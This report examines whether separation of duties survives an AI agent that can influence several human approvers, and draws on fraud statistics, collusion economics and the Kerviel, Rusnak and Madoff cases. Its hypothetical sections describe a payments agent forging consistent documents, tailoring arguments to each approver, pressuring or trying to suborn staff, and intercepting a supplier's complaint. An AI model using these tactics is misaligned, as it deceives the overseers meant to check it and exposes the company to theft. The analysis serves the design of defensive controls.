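# Can separation of duties survive an AI agent that persuades several human overseers?

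## What separation of duties is and what it assumes

Separation of duties means having different people authorise, execute, record and check a consequential action, so that no one person can carry it out and hide it. Accountants and auditors often call it "segregation of duties". Companies, banks and governments use it as a standard defence against fraud and error, and computer-security engineers have written versions of it into software since the 1970s.

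Separation of duties guards against one dishonest or careless person, or a few who would first have to find each other to collude. An AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision) poses a different risk if it can talk to everyone who checks its work. It might win their consent one after another with the same forged document or clever argument. An agent's overseers are the people who check it, whether they approve its requests beforehand or audit them later. Its approvers are the overseers whose consent it needs before an action goes ahead.

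### The duties and how organisations divide them

Bookkeeping usually separates four duties. Authorising means deciding that a transaction may go ahead. Custody means holding the asset, whether that is cash, stock or the power to move money out of a bank account. Recording means entering the transaction in the books, and reconciling means comparing the books with something outside them, such as a bank statement. The *Segregation of Duties Handbook* gives the example of a local government office where an employee called Robert receives customers' cash and takes it to the bank. Robert cannot adjust the ledger or move funds between accounts, and the three colleagues who do the other jobs never touch customers' payments. If Robert pockets some cash, the deposit should not match the records, and somebody else will see the difference.

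Atlantic Cape Community College's staff policy, *Segregation of Duties*, assigns each of the four duties to a different person and relies on audit trails, exception reports and outside review where a department is too small to do so. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) sorts the duties into three groups (authority, custody and accounting). The number varies, but the aim is always that no one who could take something also has access to the records that would show it missing.

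An approval is what GAO calls a preventive control, because it comes before the event. A reconciliation is a detective control, which finds a problem afterwards and helps only if someone corrects it in time. A payment to a thief's account may be gone by the time a reconciliation finds it, which is why organizations rely so heavily on approvals.

Two common arrangements require more than one person for the same action. Under dual control, two people must act together, as when a bank vault opens only with two combinations and no employee knows both. Under maker-checker approval, one person prepares a transaction and another reviews and releases it. The checker mostly sees what the maker has prepared, whereas both holders of a vault combination can see the vault for themselves.

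In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "separation of privilege" in their design principles for secure systems. Where feasible, a lock should need two keys, held by different people, programs or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens it. This protects against deception only if each deception reaches just one keyholder. They also recommended minimising mechanisms that all users share and depend on, since each is a possible path of influence between users. They were writing about software, but an agent that briefs every approver is a shared mechanism in much the same sense.

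David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountants' version into computing in 1987. Their model lets users change important data only through certified programs, and the system lists which users may run which programs on which data. Whoever certifies a program may not run it. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, others record the arrival of the goods and the invoice, and another authorises payment. If different people do these jobs, the books should match reality unless some of them conspire.

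### The assumption about cost and exposure

Separation of duties assumes that a wrongdoer must win over each added person separately, and that each attempt takes effort and risks exposure. For example, a clerk who can pay invoices alone can steal without involving anyone else. If payments also need a supervisor's signature, the clerk has to bribe, fool or frighten the supervisor. A supervisor who refuses a bribe then knows that the clerk is dishonest.

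The assumption can be put in symbols. Suppose the wrongdoer needs *n* people, that winning over person *i* costs *cᵢ*, and that person *i* reports the attempt with probability *rᵢ*. If the reports are independent of each other, then:

- total cost = *c₁* + *c₂* + … + *cₙ*
- chance that nobody reports = (1 − *r₁*)(1 − *r₂*)…(1 − *rₙ*)

If each *r* were 20%, an invented figure, one approach would go unreported 80% of the time and three would all go unreported about 51% of the time. Separation of duties is attractive because involving more people adds to the wrongdoer's expense and danger. But if a trick takes effort to devise but none to reuse, every *c* after the first is close to zero. And if the approvers do not recognise the attempts, every *r* is small, and the chance of escaping notice stays near 100% however many people the wrongdoer approaches.

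The bodies that write control standards accept that these arrangements can fail. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) publishes the internal control framework that most large American companies use. Among the limits "inherent in all systems of internal control", COSO names collusion, in which two or more people cooperate to get round a control, and management override, in which someone with authority sets a control aside or orders others to do so. COSO therefore holds that any system can offer at most reasonable assurance. The framework dates from 2013 but is still current. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) adapts the framework's five components and 17 principles to AI. GAO says that separation of duties can reduce the risk of management override, but that managers "cannot absolutely prevent it because of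 the risk of collusion".

*ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard on fraud, deals with what an auditor can detect, which is a narrower matter than whether a company's controls work. It states that managers can often override controls that stop other employees, even when those controls appear to be working well, and that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive to the auditor. The revised standard applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so it is not yet mandatory in early December 2026, though the IAASB encourages countries to consider adopting it early.

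Neither collusion nor override quite describes an approver whom an AI agent has fooled. Collusion is knowing cooperation, and this approver is unaware of the deception. Override requires authority, which the agent may not have. The closest entry on COSO's list is that human judgment can be faulty and subject to bias, which appears beside simple errors. An agent that talks to all the approvers could cause the same lapse in each of them, whereas people designing controls would naturally expect such lapses to affect one person at a time and a second reviewer to catch them. A "swayed approver" is a person who consents to a request that should be refused because of the agent's influence, whether or not they are aware of that influence.

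### A payments agent and three approvers

A company might use an AI agent to handle supplier payments. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record (a three-way match), writes to suppliers about discrepancies, and drafts the payment. It also drafts changes to the bank details the company keeps for each supplier. Small payments go out automatically. Large payments, and changes to the bank details of suppliers who receive them, need approval from three employees, one each in accounts payable, purchasing and treasury, and any of the three can block the request.

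Most of this already appears in accounting firms' publications. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) describes a workflow in which specialised agents do the matching, research discrepancies and contact vendors, and a coordinating agent then sends the resolved issue for final approval. Requiring more approvers for larger sums is consistent with Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, which recommends basing the amount of human review, approval and segregation of duties on the risk of each use.

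The most worrying request is a change to a supplier's bank details. Once the approvers have accepted a false account number, every later invoice from the real supplier will match its order and delivery, but the money will go to the wrong account. Possibly nobody will notice until the supplier asks why it has not been paid.

The agent need not be malicious to make such a request. It may have misread an email, followed instructions that an outsider planted in a document, or cut corners to clear a backlog. KPMG warns that agents that prioritize finishing their tasks may exploit loopholes or override controls. The approvers would see much the same request whatever the cause.

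The company's agent records the invoices, does part of the reconciling when it matches documents, and writes the summary that the approvers read. Clark and Wilson would have given those jobs to several people. KPMG describes the general problem as collapsing traditionally separate roles into a single process. The three employees all perform one duty, authorisation, so having three of them does not restore the separation between the agent's duties.

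### Five ways an approver can fail

An approver may be *deceived by false facts*, reasoning soundly from wrong information. For example, the agent attaches a forged letter in which the supplier announces a new bank. A human forger has to work on every document and keep the story consistent among colleagues who may talk to each other. An agent can produce the letter, a matching email thread and a summary of a phone call that never happened within minutes, with no contradictions between them. The approver also has nothing to report, because they don't know they were deceived.

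An approver *persuaded by argument* may have every fact right and still accept a bad reason for approving. Suppose the treasury employee knows that nobody has phoned the supplier to confirm the new account, but the agent convinces them that the call can wait because a late payment would trigger a penalty. In a separate conversation, the agent tells the purchasing employee that the factory will run out of parts. The agent gives each employee the argument most likely to work on them, without the other hearing it. A human colleague could do this too, but would need time and a good knowledge of both people. Experiments have only partly established how far an agent can sway trained staff this way.

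Someone *pressured* into consent still doubts the request but gives in for fear of the consequences. Management override often works this way on the people who receive the order. An agent cannot fire anyone, but it can mention that the finance director is waiting, copy in a manager, or raise the matter again an hour after each refusal. It can keep this up without the fatigue or embarrassment most people would feel. People of good character can give in too. The IAASB notes that otherwise honest people can commit fraud when their surroundings put enough pressure on them.

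The fourth way is collusion in the strict sense. An approver *recruited as a knowing partner* understands that the request is bad and helps anyway. The IAASB's example is suppliers paying kickbacks to a company's purchasing staff for approving inflated prices. An agent probably has the least advantage here. It can sound out many employees in private to find a receptive one, but each offer is a written message that an honest employee can forward to the auditors. However, an agent has no salary or liberty to lose, so it lacks the fear of punishment that deters people from proposing a fraud.

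Finally, an approver may be *worn down by routine*. After 500 correct requests, they approve the 501st after only a glance. This can happen without any conversation or intent. Human colleagues cause this too, but they stop work at the end of the day. An agent can send correct requests around the clock, and it may also control when the bad one arrives.

The risk of exposure differs greatly among these five. It is highest for recruitment, because the offer is itself evidence of the crime, and lowest for persuasion and routine, where a failed attempt looks like ordinary work. Extra approvers therefore deter a human who needs accomplices much more than they hinder an agent that needs only agreement. This conclusion rests on reasoning about the risks, and the size of the effect depends on the agent, the approvers and what the approvers can check for themselves.

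Human conspirators have to recruit each other, and they contradict each other, quarrel over the money and sometimes confess. Copies of an AI agent share the same model, so a copy that writes to treasury doesn't have to recruit the one that writes to purchasing, and the two will tend to make the same mistake when given the same file. KPMG contrasts this with a team of people, whose different perspectives provide natural checks, and warns that one flaw in a shared model can bias every agent at once. The warning is about agents that work with other agents, but it would apply equally to a company that replaced one of its approvers with an AI reviewer. Human approvers keep their different perspectives, but if all three work from one agent's summary, they have less information to apply them to.

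However, a company can keep every message its agent sends and compare what the agent told treasury with what it told purchasing, which it could never do with two employees talking over lunch. If one approver spots a trick, the company can search for it in all the other conversations. For this to work, the logs must show which agent did what, and KPMG cautions that shared service accounts, where several agents act under one login, weaken the audit trail.

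## What fraud data show about collusion and management override

Records of real frauds can partly test the idea that recruiting accomplices is expensive and dangerous. The largest collection comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which certifies fraud investigators and surveys them every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries of occupational fraud, meaning fraud by people against the organisation they work for.

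### What the investigators reported

Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked its examiners to describe the largest fraud each had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The median loss was $104,000, but a few very large cases raised the average to $1,457,000.

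Nearly half the frauds had more than one perpetrator, and losses rose steeply with the number of people involved:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 | 12 months |

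People find accomplices fairly often, at least in the frauds that investigators hear about. Losses from solo and group frauds overlap a good deal. A quarter of solo frauds cost $250,000 or more, and a quarter of frauds by three or more people cost $65,000 or less. The 49% figure also depends on who answered the survey, since collusion was much more common in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia than in North America and Western Europe.

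The median duration is 12 months in every row, which is odd because bigger groups should come to light sooner if each extra person adds a separate chance of a report. Perhaps the risk of a report is greatest when someone first proposes the fraud. A clerk who asks a colleague for help and is promptly reported never steals anything, and so never appears in the survey. Bigger groups may also conceal the fraud better, which would offset the extra risk. The survey can't separate these explanations.

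Not all accomplices are checkers. Other employees made up 48% of the answers about who else took part, vendors 29% and customers 11%. A supplier who pads invoices with a purchasing clerk's help is an accomplice but was never responsible for checking the clerk. The 49% therefore overstates how often people with separated duties colluded. But an approver who signs in good faith is not a perpetrator, so the solo frauds probably include some by insiders who deceived several checkers without recruiting any of them.

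The examiners also named the main weakness that allowed each fraud. They most often chose a lack of internal controls (33%), followed by override of existing controls (19%) and a lack of management review (18%). Override accounted for about a fifth of cases whether the perpetrator was an ordinary employee, a manager or an executive. That is surprising if override means a manager using authority to bypass a control, but some examiners may have used the word for any employee who got round one. The list of answers had no entry for collusion, or for a reviewer who did the job properly but was deceived by a forgery. An examiner with such a case might have chosen "lack of competent personnel in oversight roles" (7%) or "other" (6%). The 19% does not measure how often override defeats separation of duties.

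Frauds by senior people lasted longer. The median duration was 8 months for employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. The median loss also rose with seniority, from $50,000 to $475,000. Senior people's frauds may last longer because subordinates are slow to question the boss's entries. But executives also commit more financial statement fraud, which lasts a median of 24 months, so the type of fraud could explain part of the difference.

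### Why the comparisons of controls prove little

ACFE compares victim organisations that had each of 18 anti-fraud controls with those that did not. Four of them are enough to show the difficulty:

| Control | Organisations with it | Median loss with / without | Median duration with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 / $186,000 | 10 / 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 months |
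| Job rotation or compulsory leave | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 / $200,000 | 12 / 18 months |

All 18 controls are associated with lower median losses. Even a code of conduct, which a thief can ignore, is associated with the same 50% reduction as surprise audits. Organisations that write codes and rotate staff probably do many other things well, and each comparison reflects the combined benefit of all of them. The data therefore don't establish that rotation itself halves losses. Only studies that isolate the effect of rotation can show how much of the difference in losses it causes.

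ACFE overstates one of its own conclusions in the same way. It says employees whose organisations gave them fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had the training and 29% did not. But 67% of the organisations trained their employees, and adjusting for that reduces the ratio to about 1.2.

The sample contains only frauds that came to light, so it leaves out conspiracies good enough to fool everyone. It also leaves out attempts that a control stopped, so nobody can use the survey to calculate how often any control works. The survey asks each examiner for their largest case, which tilts the sample towards big frauds. The link between accomplices and losses could also run in either direction. ACFE suggests that groups steal more because they can get past more controls, but a large scheme may need more people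 to run it.

The survey's most awkward gap for someone designing an approval arrangement is that its 18 controls don't include separation of duties, so it has no comparison between organisations that separated duties and those that didn't.

### How conspirators recruit each other

Interviews and court records give a better idea of why accomplices join. Albrecht, Holland and colleagues, in *The Role of Power in Financial Statement Fraud Schemes*, traced a conspiracy at a large American company that they had agreed not to name. The chief financial officer began by bringing forward revenue from later periods to meet Wall Street analysts' profit forecasts. When there was no more revenue to bring forward, he turned to accounting entries with no support. He recruited four senior accounting staff, who recruited controllers at the company's subsidiaries, who recruited their own staff. More than 30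 people eventually took part, and even the leaders did not know how many there were. The fraud lasted over four years and totaled between $1 billion and $3 billion.

Motives changed as recruitment moved down the hierarchy. Several executives got promotions and higher salaries, and nearly everyone held stock options that rose in value. Others feared dismissal. People recruited in the third and fourth rounds usually knew little about the scheme and made the entries because a superior told them to, or because they felt they did not understand what was going on.

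Albrecht and colleagues explain this with five sources of power that the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven set out in 1959. A recruiter may be able to reward people (reward power) or punish them (coercive power). People may also defer to the recruiter's knowledge (expert power) or position (legitimate power), or admire and trust the recruiter (referent power). In the proposed model, rewards and threats work best for pressuring a recruit. Knowledge and position work best for convincing the recruit that the scheme is feasible and, together with trust, for supplying excuses.

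The model was untested when it was published, and the paper acknowledges that testing it would be difficult. All five kinds of power appear in the paper's case, but almost any large company has all five. People giving evidence about a fraud also have good reason to claim that they only followed orders. The chain of recruitment is stronger evidence than the ranking of the powers.

*The Ties that Bind* (Free and Murphy, 2015) drew on interviews with 37 convicted people who had committed fraud with others. It found that their reasons for joining depended on the bond between the offenders. Some sought personal gain, some wanted to make the organisation they worked for look more successful, and others acted out of loyalty to a spouse, relative or close friend. In QSB Insight's *Partners in White Collar Crime*, Pamela Murphy said that personal gain was the bond for 21 of the 37. The two researchers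 had interviewed 63 prisoners in three US federal prisons without collusion in mind, and almost 60% brought up accomplices themselves. Murphy also said that few people consider that someone may join a fraud unknowingly, or without fully understanding what it involves.

Money seems less important in other samples. Suh et al. interviewed former top executives about major accounting frauds and concluded that complex social processes mattered more than financial payoffs. The findings may differ because the prisoners in Free and Murphy's study included credit card fraudsters and money launderers, who needed partners with particular skills, whereas an executive already has a staff. Both studies also rely on offenders to explain their own motives.

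Most of these recruiters relied on a shared gain or an existing relationship, which an AI agent would have trouble matching. The exception was the recruitment of the junior accountants in the outer circle of Albrecht's case, who went along because they were told to and poorly understood the entries. They are the closest human parallel to an approver whom an agent has persuaded. An agent that knows the file better than its approvers has a form of expert power over them, and if it acts for the finance director, it also has some of the director's authority.

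### When the order comes from above

A manager who overrides controls can order subordinates to help instead of asking them. A study by Mark Beasley and three other accounting professors, published by COSO in 2010, examined 347 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of fraudulent financial reporting between 1998 and 2007. The SEC named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 89% of the cases. These were allegations, and a regulator has reasons to pursue senior people, so the 89% can't be applied to fraud in general. Only 6% of the cases in ACFE's survey involved false financial statements. But the executives in Beasley's cases were often the superiors of the people who kept and checked the books.

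The best-known example is the American telephone company WorldCom. In October 2000 two mid-level accountants, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, learned that the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, wanted to cut the quarter's reported costs by $828 million by drawing on reserves for other bills. They had no documents to justify the change. They made the entries and then planned to resign, but stayed after Sullivan spoke to them. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account in 2003, he assured them that they had done nothing illegal, promised to take responsibility himself and asked them to stay until the company was through its difficulties.

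In 2001 the company began recording ordinary network costs as if they were long-term investments, which removed about $3.8 billion from its expenses. Internal auditors under Cynthia Cooper found the entries in 2002 and reported them to the board's audit committee. Vinson went to prison for five months.

Vinson and Normand knew from the start that something was wrong, so better evidence would not have helped them much. They needed a way to refuse that did not depend on Sullivan. An approver whom an AI agent has deceived, by contrast, is free to refuse but sees no reason to. Fixing only one of these problems leaves a company exposed to the other.

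### Tirole's model of a side deal

Economists have described more exactly what it takes for a checker and the person being checked to cooperate. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published in a journal in 1986, models three parties: a worker who produces something, a supervisor who watches the worker, and a principal who employs both and relies on the supervisor's reports. (Economists call the worker "the agent", which has nothing to do with AI.) Tirole's examples of the supervisor include a foreman, an auditor, a restaurant's maître d' and a PhD adviser.

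In the main example, the worker makes parts and the supervisor inspects a sample of them. The principal knows that the parts have arrived but cannot judge their quality in time to base anyone's pay on it. If no secret payments are possible, the principal can simply pay the supervisor a flat wage, which removes any reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the supervisor reports more faults.

If the worker and supervisor can secretly pay each other, the principal learns nothing from the supervisor's reports. In an invented example, the worker loses $1,000 when the supervisor reports faults. A false report of perfect quality costs the supervisor nothing and saves the worker $1,000, so a bribe of $400 leaves them both better off. More generally, if *w(r)* is the worker's pay after a report *r* and *s(r)* is the supervisor's, the pair will pick whichever report makes *w(r)* + *s(r)* largest,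 regardless of what the supervisor saw, and divide the money between them.

Paying the supervisor to find faults does not solve the problem in this example, because the pair can agree beforehand to cancel out any incentives the principal sets. The principal would do better not to hire a supervisor. Tirole describes the example as extreme. If the principal can also observe a result connected with quality, such as the number of parts that customers return, the supervisor's pay can depend on that result and supervision becomes useful again.

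A side deal therefore needs a gain to share and some way to make both parties keep their word, since no court will enforce a bribe. Tirole expects most hidden payments to be favours rather than cash, and argues that long relationships help to enforce them. This may be one reason organisations hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants between posts. As evidence of such coalitions, he cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a state accounting office and the national tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers, and that managers struggled to get information from them.

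The model has one supervisor, but its logic extends to several approvers. Let *G* be the total gain from a false approval. Let *K₀* be what the person proposing the fraud expects to lose through exposure or betrayal, and let *K₁* to *Kₙ* be the same for each of *n* approvers who join. A division of the money that leaves everyone better off exists only if:

*G* > *K₀* + *K₁* + … + *Kₙ*

For example, suppose a fraud would yield $30,000 and has an expected cost of $8,000 for each person involved. With one approver, two people are involved and their costs total $16,000. With two approvers the total is $24,000, so a deal is still possible. With three it is $32,000, and at least one person would lose by taking part. This is the economic case for adding approvers. Larger payments need more of them because the gain grows with the payment, while the number of people who must share it stays the same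 unless the company raises it.

A company can also make collusion riskier. Felli and Hortala-Vallve show how a principal can pay someone to walk out of a side deal and report what they learned while negotiating it. Anyone who proposes a side deal must then worry that the other person will report it.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to collusion without a false report, in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. Routine can also lead an approver to stop checking, without any payment.

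### Which of these costs an AI agent escapes

In the earlier example, a company's payments agent submits a false bank account for a supplier. If all three approvers believe the forged letter, they want no share of the money and expect no punishment, so *K₁*, *K₂* and *K₃* are all zero, and the condition no longer depends on the number of approvers. There may also be no gain to divide, because the agent may have made a mistake.

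Deception also needs no enforcement, because the approvers have made no promise that they might break. In Tirole's model, rotation works by making secret promises harder to enforce, so that argument for rotation does not apply to deception, although there may be others. A reward for reporting a side deal has the same weakness, because it relies on an approver who has received a corrupt offer and knows it.

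Investigators also lose many of their usual clues when the perpetrator is an AI agent. In ACFE's survey, 84% of perpetrators showed at least one behavioural warning sign. The most common were living beyond their means (39%) and financial difficulties (29%). Others included an unwillingness to share duties. For *Coping with Fraud Offending Over Time*, Andon and Free interviewed 42 serious offenders and found that they often felt guilt, shame and fear of detection as the fraud went on. An AI agent has no bank balance or lifestyle for colleagues to notice, and the approvers it has deceived behave normally because they have nothing to hide.

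The usual obstacles to collusion return if the agent needs a knowing partner. Suppose the treasury employee phones the supplier on a number that the agent did not provide and learns that the account is false. The request can then succeed only if the employee agrees to hide this and risk dismissal and prosecution. The agent has no salary to share, but it might offer favours, such as clearing the employee's backlog or paying a friend's invoice early, which would count as hidden payments in Tirole's sense. The employee would have little reason to trust a promise from software that the company could replace next month. The agent might threaten to reveal the employee's part in the fraud, though that would also reveal the false account. If an outsider is controlling the agent through planted instructions, the outsider could offer real money through it, and the company would then face ordinary bribery.

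This suggests that evidence from outside the agent's reach both catches individual forgeries and forces an agent that could have relied on deception to try pressure or recruitment instead. Each honest approver is then a separate obstacle again. The benefit is smaller if the agent can persuade an approver to skip the phone call.

Third parties can also still expose the fraud, up to a point. Tips brought 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey to light, compared with 15% for internal audit, the next most common source. Employees supplied 55% of those tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. An agent that deceives the approvers probably prevents some of the employee tips, but the supplier that has not been paid will still complain. However, the agent in this company handles the correspondence with suppliers, so it may be the first to read the complaint, and it could reply that the payment is on its way.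 The supplier needs a way to reach a person without going through the agent.

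## How single insiders satisfied many separate checkers

A wrongdoer who can satisfy each checker with an explanation does not need accomplices. Jérôme Kerviel at the French bank Société Générale, John Rusnak at the American bank Allfirst, and the New York fund manager Bernard Madoff each came close to this while running a large fraud. Many of their checkers noticed something wrong and asked about it, then closed the query when they got an answer.

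### Kerviel and the 74 alerts

Kerviel's job was to trade a kind of option linked to share prices and to protect the bank against the resulting risk. From 2005 he also placed large unauthorised bets on the stock market and hid them by entering fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. In January 2008 his bets reached €49 billion. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing them over three days, or €4.9 billion after deducting his hidden 2007 profits.

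Kerviel's managers checked his work, as did operations, accounting, risk management, compliance and a support team for the traders. The bank's inspectors later defined an alert as any email exchange in which a control department dealt with an anomaly in his transactions. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008) lists 74 alerts between June 2006 and January 2008. The inspectors linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. The Risk.net article *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* gives 93 alerts.

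| What the staff were checking | Alerts | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits | 25 | Blamed known problems with recording trades, told Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Monthly differences between trading and accounting figures | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones; managers who heard about them did not react |
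| Differences between front- and back-office records | 10 | Did not verify his answers or tell their superiors |
| Large changes in account balances | 7 | Confirmed only that internal management data explained the balances |
| Details of new trades | 6 | Did not verify his answers or tell their superiors |
| Differences between the bank and its subsidiary | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
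| Exposure to individual counterparties | 2 | Passed the alert to a support team, which did not try to understand his explanation |
| Settlement, clearing and brokers' fees | 5 | Accepted corrections without proof, or checked only what the procedure required |
| Regulatory capital | 1 | Pursued the question until it exposed the fraud |

The inspectors found only three cases of staff failing to follow procedure. Most procedures required staff to clear discrepancies, but not to check whether the trader's explanation was true. Kerviel often cleared discrepancies himself by cancelling or modifying the trade, and seven times he used a forged email. The bank had no check on cancelled or modified trades, though one would probably have exposed him.

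Questions from outside the bank did not expose Kerviel either. In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex sent two letters asking about his trading, one of which mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. To verify his explanations, the compliance department passed them to his manager, who did not react.

Two months later, the bank caught Kerviel through a calculation made for another purpose. On January 7, 2008, the risk department saw a huge exposure to one outside firm, which came from eight fictitious trades. A member of the support team asked Kerviel about it and later admitted to not understanding his answer. He cancelled the trades on January 9, and the alert was closed the next morning. But the accountants calculating the bank's capital requirements used data sent on January 8, so their figures still included all eight trades.

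They also needed an explanation that made sense, because they had to decide how to treat the trades. Several found Kerviel's answers incomprehensible and told each other so. One looked for evidence of an approval that Kerviel said their department had given, and found none. On January 17 five people questioned him in one meeting, where he changed his account of who the counterparty was. Colleagues then asked him for a signed contract, and he produced another forgery the next day. A manager suggested phoning the supposed counterparty, and the call revealed that the trades did not exist.

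Kerviel may not have acted entirely alone. Société Générale's inspectors found signs that a trading assistant, who had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, had colluded with him, but they left the question to the courts. Kerviel insisted that his superiors knew what he was doing, which they denied. The French news site Mediapart described a later report that cast doubt on his direct superior's ignorance, given all the alerts in 2007. If his managers did know, their part was closer to management override than to deception. Even so, accountants and back-office staff elsewhere in the bank accepted his explanations.

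### Rusnak and the missing confirmations

Rusnak traded currencies in Baltimore for Allfirst, which belonged to Allied Irish Banks (AIB). He had lost $691.2 million by February 2002, much of it on the Japanese yen, and hid the losses by recording options that did not exist. AIB gave the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and the consultancy Promontory Financial Group 30 days to investigate. Their *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002) is better known as the Ludwig report.

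Allfirst had a back office to confirm trades with the other party, a middle office to measure risk, internal auditors, and a two-person risk assessment team for the whole bank. Above Rusnak were a manager and the treasurer, and above them AIB in Dublin. The investigators did not count every query, but they described several that could have exposed him:

| Date | Who raised it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
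| April 1999 | Back and middle offices, about accounts they could not check properly | Rusnak and his managers replied that the two offices did not understand the accounts. The managers promised to review every trade, but the investigators found no evidence that they did |
| March 2000 | AIB's group treasurer, after Citibank asked about a payment of over $1 billion | Staff learned that Citibank owed Allfirst a larger sum in return. This was true, but nobody asked why the amounts were so big |
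| Early 2001 | Accountants and internal auditors | Rusnak's manager told them that the strategy was relatively low risk |
| May 2001 | AIB's chief executive, after a tip from the market | Allfirst's treasurer reported average daily turnover of $159 million. Turnover after that was at least three or four times as high |
| Autumn 2001 | The SEC, about cash flows | Finance staff asked internal audit to look closely at trading in a future audit |
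| January 2002 | AIB, about open positions of over $100 million | Rusnak said that the figures were wrong |

None of these queries led anyone to ask the banks named in his records whether the options existed. The back-office employee who should have asked had stopped confirming many of the options, on the grounds that they came in offsetting pairs.

Internal auditors came close in August 2000, when they tested whether 25 transactions had proper confirmations. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine, although about half of the 63 currency options on the books were fake. The investigators calculated that testing one more would have raised the chance of finding a fake to about 75%, and testing four more would have raised it to over 95%. (This assumes that the auditors would have recognised a fake when they saw one.)

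The employee's supervisor uncovered the fraud partly by chance. In December 2001 he noticed two trade tickets without confirmations on the employee's desk and, by his account, ordered the employee to confirm all such trades. On January 30, 2002, he found two more unconfirmed tickets and had the employee call the Asian banks that night. The banks either had no record of the options or did not trade them. Rusnak then supplied twelve written confirmations, which staff thought looked fake, and on February 4 he did not come to work.

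The investigators had no firm basis to conclude that anyone in Allfirst's treasury besides Rusnak knew of the fraud. Rusnak refused to speak to them, and they never spoke to the traders he dealt with at other firms. AIB's chief executive still believed that people outside the bank had helped Rusnak, according to The Irish Times' *Ludwig report on AIB scandal causes heads to roll at Allfirst*.

### Madoff and the evidence that arrived

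Madoff told clients he was trading shares and options for them, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC was supposed to catch such schemes. Its inspector general, David Kotz, led the inquiry behind the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) and summarised it for the US Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009).

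Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's investment business and carried out three examinations and two investigations. One complainant sent versions of the same complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The examiners and enforcement staff caught Madoff in contradictions, but mostly dealt with them by asking him to explain, and they accepted his answers even when these seemed implausible.

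No SEC team ever verified Madoff's trading through an independent party, though several started to. In 1992 examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for American brokers, but got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination the staff drafted a request for trading data from the industry's own regulator, the National Association of Securities Dealers, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.

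The SEC twice received evidence against Madoff and did not act on it. Madoff said a financial institution cleared his trades, but the institution replied to the SEC that his account had shown no activity in the period in question. The assistant director who received the reply did not follow up, and the examiners under him testified that they never saw it. In another case, enforcement staff learned from NASD that Madoff had held no options on a given date, and they took no further steps. Independent evidence should therefore go to someone who knows what answer to expect and must act if a different one arrives.

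Madoff's scheme ended in December 2008, when he confessed as clients withdrew their money during the financial crisis. Kotz found no evidence that an improper connection with Madoff had influenced the SEC's work.

### Why so many queries led nowhere

Each query ended when the immediate problem went away. Rusnak exceeded Allfirst's $100 million limit for currency trades with the Swiss bank UBS by $86 million, and staff recorded this as "trader error". Similar errors accumulated over the rest of the year, but many of the trades had settled by the time anyone noticed. A checker who investigated every error of this kind would get little else done. Ten errors by the same trader are much more suspicious than one, but a checker who sees only the tenth doesn't know about the other nine.

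The person under suspicion also supplied most of the evidence. Allfirst's risk staff used exchange rates that passed through Rusnak's own computer. An analyst who discovered this in July 2000 wrote, "This is a failed procedure", and was told that the bank would not pay $10,000 for a separate data feed. The bank took 14 months to fix the problem. Rusnak had altered the rates, but even after the fix nobody checked whether he had done so.

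An insider's explanations often reached checkers through someone they trusted more than him. When the middle office questioned a discrepancy in July 2007, Kerviel's assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged. AIB's accountants heard about Rusnak's strategy from colleagues at Allfirst, who had heard it from his manager. Several people could therefore vouch for the same unverified claim, and it looked better supported each time someone did.

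No checker could see all the queries together. At Société Générale, a monthly spreadsheet that would have shown the unusual cost of Kerviel's trading went only to a manager five levels above him, who was too senior to study it in detail. Allfirst's middle office and credit staff each thought the other was responsible for investigating breaches of credit limits. Two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until he told one team that the other already had the information it wanted.

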